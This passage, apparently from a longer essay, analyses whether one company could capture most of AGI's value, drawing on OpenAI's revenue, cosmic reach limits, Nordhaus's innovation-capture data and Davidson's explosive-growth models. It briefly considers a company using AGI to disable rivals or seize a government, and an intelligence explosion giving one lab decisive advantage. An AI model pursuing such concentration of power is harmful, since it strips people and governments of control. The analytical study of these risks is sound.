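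Loizos read the soft promise back to Altman in the 2023 interview. "I mean in some sense that's what's happening," he replied, according to the automatic transcript in *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)*. He said OpenAI had built something "deeply imperfect" that it could not work out how to monetise, and other people had found uses for it by experimenting. He conceded that this was not quite the same as asking the system for the answer. The difference was larger than that, because customers, not the system, had found the business. But he had been right that OpenAI could build a general system first and discover later how to make money from it.

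He was modest about money in that interview. He described OpenAI's revenue as "not much" and hoped competition would to some degree make AI a cheap commodity. He also said the cap gave OpenAI no incentive to "capture all of the infinite dollars out there", which is close to what he had said about the light cone. Microsoft committed its $10 billion that same month, so he was still willing to play down profits in public at an important moment for fundraising.

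By 2025 Altman was making a slightly stronger claim about what AI could do. He told Andreessen Horowitz that OpenAI had several times asked its current model what the company should do and received "an insightful answer we missed". He gave no examples, so it is unclear whether any of the advice concerned revenue.

ChatGPT raised OpenAI's income far more than the API had. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 as a free research preview. Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that people adopted it on a scale that "no one predicted". The company soon added a paid subscription and then sold versions to businesses. In February 2026 it began showing advertisements, which Altman had once called a last resort. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue.

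Merchant thinks OpenAI didn't need a machine to find this answer. He thinks the business was clear from the start, because employers will buy whatever promises to cut their labour costs. His view fits the growth of sales to businesses, but it explains ChatGPT less well, since ChatGPT became popular with the public before OpenAI had a version to sell to companies.

OpenAI usually reports annualised revenue, an informal measure that extends a short period's revenue over a year. This figure was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. It was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that it had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below OpenAI's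 expectations.

OpenAI's actual revenue is a firmer measure. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But Landymore reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, close to the highest of the figures Altman told the Stanford students he did not care about.

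However, Altman had promised investors a return, and revenue is only a step towards one. OpenAI does not yet make the profits to pay for it. Its early investors have become much richer on paper because later investors have paid far more for a share of the company, partly because they hope AGI will make money.

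## Whether one company could capture that much value

For Altman's remark to come true, AGI would have to create an enormous amount of value, one company would have to reach it far ahead of everyone else, and that company would have to keep most of the value instead of passing it on to customers, rivals and governments. An argument that AGI will transform the economy supports only the first of these conditions. Penicillin, for example, saved millions of lives without making any one company dominant.

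As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI creates value on the scale Altman had in mind, a 20% chance that one company would then be far ahead, and a 10% chance that such a company would keep most of the value. The chance of all three is 1%. If AGI were certain to create that much value, the chance would rise only to 2%.

### How much of the universe anyone could reach

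Read literally, the remark is about everything our civilisation could ever affect. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this region the affectable universe and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light-years. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those in the observable universe.

The limit exists because space is expanding. Let *a*(*t*) be the factor by which the distances between far-off galaxies will have grown after a time *t*, so that *a* = 1 today. In a short time d*t*, light travels a distance *c* d*t*. On a map that shows where the galaxies are now, this counts as only *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*), because the map's distances have stretched in the meantime. The furthest that light leaving Earth today can ever get on that map is the sum of all these steps:

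*D* = ∫ *c* d*t*/*a*(*t*), from now to the infinite future.

If space stopped expanding, *D* would be infinite. But under the standard model of cosmology, distances between far-off galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they doubled at that rate from today, *D* would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years. Ord's figure is slightly lower because space is expanding a little faster now than it will in the long run. He warns that the limit might not exist if the expansion stopped accelerating, though measurements so far fit the standard model.

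Spacecraft are slower than light, and their speed greatly affects how much matter they can reach because volume grows with the cube of distance. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach a thousandth of the matter that light could, or roughly 20 million galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates the number of galaxies within reach at three launch speeds.

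| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.13 billion |

Their highest figure is well below Ord's 20 billion, partly because they counted only bright galaxies and assumed that unpowered probes would lose speed as space expanded.

Armstrong and Sandberg also described how a civilisation might spread to other galaxies. Machines would take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors would power the launch of self-copying probes, each carrying a 30-gram payload that could build whatever it needed on arrival. Sending probes to every galaxy within reach would take at most six hours of the collectors' output. With 500-tonne payloads it would take up to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. They thought their assumptions about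 dust and rocket efficiency were the weakest. If intergalactic space held ten times as much large dust as they supposed, probes would have trouble getting beyond our small group of galaxies.

This argument is about what physics allows, and it assumes technology that nobody has. But it suggests that energy would not be the main obstacle for an owner of very advanced AI. It doesn't settle how much of the matter would be useful, since by Ord's count 98% of it is dark matter and thin intergalactic gas, which we may never be able to use.

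### What ownership would mean at that distance

An investor on Earth could never receive anything from seven-eighths of this region. A probe that reached the edge of the affectable universe could never return, because the space behind it expands too fast. Ord shows that the furthest point from which a ship or signal could get back is half the radius, about 8 billion light-years away. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume.

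The nearer eighth would be little better as an investment. A reply from its most distant galaxies would arrive only after tens of billions of years, and no court could enforce a contract for that long. Nearly all of the light cone is worthless to the people Altman was worried about if he meant value as a venture capitalist does. If he meant it as Bostrom does, capturing it means deciding what the settlers build and who gets to live there.

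A company would have to settle those questions before launch, by building its wishes into the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg give one reason to think this could work. Their probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, so only two or three generations of copies would separate the original civilisation from its most distant colonies. That leaves fewer chances for the plan to change. But Ord points out that a civilisation's values could still drift over billions of years until something quite different had replaced it.

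In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose a way to govern such colonies. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a narrow set of rules and copies itself into any further probes. The rules are meant to prevent atrocities and reckless expansion, but a company that wanted to own distant galaxies would need a similar system with far more extensive rules. Delaney and Taylor list drawbacks of even their modest version, including constant surveillance, the risk that every copy fails in the same way, and the difficulty of correcting a mistake.

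The law would do little to help a company capture that value. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon, planets or stars, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A company powerful enough to settle other galaxies might ignore the treaty, but it would then hold those galaxies by force, and its investors' legal rights would mean very little.

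### Whether an early start in space would last

Capturing most of the solar system's resources is more realistic than capturing the light cone. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company might use resources in the solar system to make a temporary technological lead permanent, without fighting anyone.

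Self-copying machines show how this could happen. If a company's machines doubled in number every month, it would have 4,096 times as many after a year. A rival that started a year later with identical machines would grow just as fast, but it would always have 1/4,096 as many. When the two ran out of material, the first company would have 99.98% of it. This calculation assumes that the rival could not copy a better design, take some of the material by force or persuade a government to share it out.

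Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse studied whether the first to expand into space could keep others out by occupying scarce places, such as the best lunar sites, or by shooting down rivals' rockets at launch. According to Forethought's *Our research*, which summarises their paper, they thought it about 85% likely that growth in space would give the first mover a large lead from which others could recover. They put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage at about 5%. These estimates are judgements about an unprecedented situation, but 5% is much lower than a confident winner-take-all view would require.

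An early start matters even less between galaxies. Ord calculates that the expansion of space carries about three galaxies out of reach each year. That is roughly one in five billion of the galaxies within reach, so losing 1% would take 50 million years. A small increase in speed matters far more than an early start. A probe travelling at 99.1% of the speed of light would overtake one that left a year earlier at 99% after about 1,000 light-years, and the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. The first company would therefore keep its lead only if it could stop its rivals from launching.

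Whether one company could capture that much value depends on what happens on or near Earth. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, guessed that there was so much room for growth on Earth that one country could gain a decisive advantage without going to space. If he is right, a company would capture the light cone by first taking control of Earth's economy.

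### What innovators have kept in the past

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers. He based this on a comparison of productivity with prices and profits. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving as profit, unless competition forces it to cut the price.

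The figure is low for two reasons. Innovators kept only about 7% of the value at first, and Nordhaus judged that competitors then wore away about 20% of their extra profit each year. A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Suppose an innovation is worth the same amount to society every year, the innovator starts with a share *s* of it, and that share shrinks at a rate *λ*. If people discount future income at a rate *r*, the innovator's share of the total present value is

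*s* × *r*/(*r* + *λ*).

With *s* at 7%, *λ* at 20% and *r* at 9%, the result is 2.2%. The table shows how much would have to change for a company to keep most of the value.

| Share kept at first | Rate at which it shrinks each year | Share of total present value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 100% | 20% | 31% |
| 100% | 1% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Even a company that began by keeping all the value would end up with less than a third of it if competitors caught up at the usual speed. A discount rate of 9% also makes the distant future almost irrelevant. But for someone who cared about the whole future, as talk of the light cone suggests, any steady percentage loss would eventually reduce the company's share to almost nothing. A share that shrank by 1% a year would fall below 0.005% within a thousand years.

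Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended his estimates to major industries and reached the same conclusion. His result is a good starting point for judging a new technology, but it is an average, and some innovators captured much more. It also comes from a period when courts enforced competition law and each invention replaced only some of what people do. If AGI added $100 trillion a year to the world economy, even 2.2% of that would be $2.2 trillion a year, several times any company's current annual profit.

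### What could make AGI different

An AGI that could do most jobs would have an unusually large market, because employers could buy it in place of almost any worker. How much of the value its seller kept would depend on competition. Suppose a person charges $50 for a task that an AI can do for $1 in running costs, so the AI creates $49 of value. If only one company sells the AI, it can charge $49 and keep $48, or 98% of the value. If a competitor forces the price down to $2, the seller keeps $1, or about 2%, close to the share Nordhaus found.

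A company might also decide not to sell its AGI. It could use the AGI to design products, run factories and trade in financial markets, and keep the proceeds. Competitors then couldn't use the AGI or learn from its outputs. But the company would have to enter many industries at once, and it would need customers, as well as land, materials and factories that other people own. Davidson raises the possibility that AI companies could earn enough to buy most of the world's physical capital over time.

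AI research is the most important case, because an AI that improved AI could widen its owner's lead. In a paper that Forethought summarises, Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that AI able to do all AI research could start a runaway feedback loop even without more chips. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers a century of technological progress happening in a few years. A company that reached that pace first might have time to invent things its competitors could not understand.

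Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, output can pay for more workers, which produce more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the size of the economy at the start and *k* is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with 60% of the world's output would always have 60% if everyone grew at the same rate. Under this equation, a larger economy grows faster and its share rises. The equation eventually gives an infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before growth meets some physical limit. The table shows the leader's share during the run-up to that point in a world with two economies that do not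 trade.

| Time elapsed before the leader's output becomes infinite | Leader that starts with 60% | Leader that starts with 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% | 52% |
| 90% | 86% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |

Davidson notes that if the smaller economies traded with one another, they would grow as one large economy, so the leader would need more than half of world output at the start. It would also have to do without goods that only other countries make, such as the machines used to produce advanced chips. He thinks a country might accept losing these goods if it expected to recover within weeks. The objection he finds most convincing is that other countries could copy what the leader invents. He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop this copying.

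He considers a single company less likely to succeed than a country, but still "strikingly plausible". A company's small starting size is a serious obstacle. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, or roughly 0.05% of a world economy of $100 trillion. It would have to grow a thousandfold to reach half of the world economy. Its revenue roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and at that pace it would take a little over six years, but few companies grow that fast for long. A company is also more vulnerable than a country because it has no army and depends on laws, power stations and police that it doesn't control.

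In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, another paper that Forethought summarises, Ord argues that the growth towards infinity in the most explosive forecasts is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires each trip around the feedback loop to take less and less time, until it takes almost none. If training a new model always took at least a month, AI could still improve faster than exponentially, but it would not follow the curve in Davidson's equation.

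A company might also bypass the market and use its AGI to disable competitors or seize control of a government. Nordhaus's 2% estimate would not apply then, because he measured what firms earned by selling things. This would be the surest way for the company to keep nearly all the value, but its investors might not benefit, because whoever controlled the AGI would have little need to honour their shares.

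### What pushes the other way

Rivals can learn a great deal from a product that is on sale. Davidson notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single graph made similar systems much easier to build. The graph showed that the model did better when it used more computing power on a question. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers a leading model gives to paying customers, which is called distillation. They can learn from robots and chips by buying them and taking them apart.

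The leader could protect its secrets by selling less, but it would earn less. Davidson describes an American AI that tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. If one American company controls such AI, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several companies offer it, the German firm may keep most of the gain. The new robots will be in Germany in both cases. Each competing AI company would want the sale even if American companies as a group would do better to refuse.

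Copying might become harder once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would fall sharply, because no human employee would know the secrets and spies could not infiltrate a company staffed by AI. The commenter thought that a lead of years would then be decisive, and a lead of months might be, provided that the rest of the world did not attack the leader or cut off its trade. This is a strong reply, but it applies only after AI has taken over the research, and only if the AI itself never leaks anything.

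Technology can also spread slowly. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) points out that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali. A poor country lacks the capital and institutions to use what others have invented, even if it can freely read about it. A rival AI laboratory has engineers, chips and investors, so the comparison is better evidence about which countries would benefit from AGI than about which companies would.

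Open-weight models also push prices down. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. In the earlier example, suppose an open-weight model could do nine out of ten tasks at a running cost of $1. A company with a better model could still charge $49 for the tenth task, but it would have to charge close to cost for the other nine. It would keep about 10% of the value instead of 98%.

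Altman expects something like this. In an interview on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* in July 2026, he said that he would prefer competitors not to distil OpenAI's models, but that this was not among his ten biggest worries. According to Long Yue's Chinese translation in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he always assumed that good, cheap models would exist. He accepted that raw intelligence was becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price. He thought OpenAI's lasting advantages would be the scale of its computing, its place in customers' daily work, a familiar brand and an ability to keep cutting costs. He also said that OpenAI did not want to swallow every other company.

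Altman still expected very large sums, and thought that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would easily pay for training new models. A 10% margin on $3 trillion, for example, would be $300 billion a year. That would make OpenAI one of the most profitable companies in history, but it is only 0.3% of what the world now produces. Altman also had reasons to sound relaxed, since he was speaking on an investors' podcast while governments were paying close attention to the power of AI companies. But his forecast fits his essay from the previous year, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he predicted that the cost of intelligence would fall to near the cost of electricity and wrote that superintelligence should not be "too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

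In his 2025 interview with Stratechery, Altman called the transistor his favourite historical comparison for AGI. He expected AGI to be cheap and plentiful, to spread into everything and not to set any company apart by itself. The transistor's history fits his argument. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first one in 1947 and licensed it to other firms. In 1956 AT&T settled a federal antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. Transistors then transformed the world economy, and AT&T received very little of the value.

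But some chip companies later became extremely valuable by mastering steps that others could not easily copy, such as making the most advanced chips. Computing on a huge scale might give AI companies a similar advantage. The comparison with the transistor also leaves out the strongest reason to expect a monopoly, which is that AGI, unlike a transistor, might be able to invent a better version of itself.

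Governments could prevent a monopoly or help to create one. They can tax profits, break up companies, force them to license their technology or take them over. In 2017, Brockman had already imagined that OpenAI might become a government project. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise that America will win the AI race. A government that thinks this way is unlikely to let a company's shareholders own the country's decisive advantage outright. It might, however, protect the leading company by keeping foreign competitors from buying chips or using the company's models. In Davidson's account, stopping the spread of technology would take this sort of government effort. The company could end up with a larger share of the world's wealth but much less control over that wealth.

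### How close the race was in late 2026

OpenAI did not behave like a monopolist in the autumn of 2026. Its revenue stalled after the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, whereas a company with no close competitors could have disappointed its customers without losing much business. Altman also reportedly warned staff about losing ground, and he and Brockman called for limits that every leading laboratory would obey. Both actions would make little sense if OpenAI had a commanding lead.

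Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day. That popularity is a great advantage in selling subscriptions and advertisements, but it had not given OpenAI a monopoly, because most users can try another chatbot in minutes. Business customers take longer to switch, which is presumably why Altman now emphasises OpenAI's place in their daily work.

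When investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion in November, they clearly were not paying for a good chance of owning the light cone. Even if the whole price reflected the chance of OpenAI soon becoming worth $100 trillion, that chance would be only 1.25%. If investors expected to wait fifteen years and wanted a return of 10% a year, it would be about 5%. They might have thought the outcome more likely than this and still paid no more if they doubted that a government would let them keep the money.

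The gap between countries' models was also small. In another paper summarised on Forethought's website, Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than its lead of a few months. Among companies, if AI took over research, a laboratory with more chips could run more artificial researchers than a rival whose models are equally good today.

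It is harder to establish how much AI is already speeding up that research. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were reporting two or three times their former productivity, and he called AI's contribution to AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". But a researcher's sense of being more productive is a poor measure of how fast a field advances. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would move only twice as fast unless the other half also got shorter.

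Eth and Davidson identify two parts of AI research that are hard to speed up in this way. Training a new system takes months, and testing a new idea often requires expensive experiments. They think researchers could find ways around both. In a separate paper, Davidson argues that shortages of training data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The gains so far are therefore compatible both with AI continuing to make research somewhat faster at every laboratory and with AI removing the last human bottleneck at one of them, which would suddenly make its research much faster.

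Altman's remarks in the July interview suggested that the race to AGI was still undecided. He said that AGI was very close, but that OpenAI's models could not yet learn continuously or carry out complex physical tasks on their own. If the leading companies were still roughly level when one of them reached AGI, customers would soon have a choice of suppliers, and prices would probably fall towards costs, as they did in Nordhaus's data. This is the best argument against expecting an early monopoly, and it gets stronger the longer no company takes a clear lead.

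It does not settle what would happen if AI began to improve itself. In Davidson's equation, a leader that starts with 51% of the total has 98% near the end, so starting out roughly equal would not stop one company from pulling far ahead. But the follower is on the same curve and always reaches the leader's current position after the same delay. If the run-up took two years, that delay would be about one month. A month's lead would hardly matter for most of the two years, but in the last weeks it would make the leader many times more capable than its rival. The outcome would then depend on whether the leader was willing and able to use that month to stop the rival from catching up.
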